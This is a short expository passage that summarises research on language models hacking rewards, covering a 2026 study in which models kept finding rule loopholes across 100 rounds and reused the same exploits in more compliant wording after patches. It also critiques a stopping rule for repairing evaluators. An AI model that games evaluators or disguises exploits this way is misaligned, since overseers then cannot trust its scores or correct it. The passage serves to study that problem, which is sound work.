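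*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) followed repairs for much longer, in simulations of how societies close loopholes in their rules. Over 100 rounds in five settings, the models kept finding loopholes. Many patches changed only the wording that the last exploit relied on, so a later answer could use the same mechanism in more compliant language. The best scores mostly came early, even though the models kept finding loopholes. The total number of loopholes found can only rise, so it is a poor guide to whether the remaining ones are serious.

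A designer has to decide without a proof when to stop repairing an evaluator. Zhong and colleagues stopped after three failed attacks in a row and labelled the evaluator "robust against the current hacker". An attacker that succeeds on 20 percent of independent attempts will still fail three times in a row about half the time.
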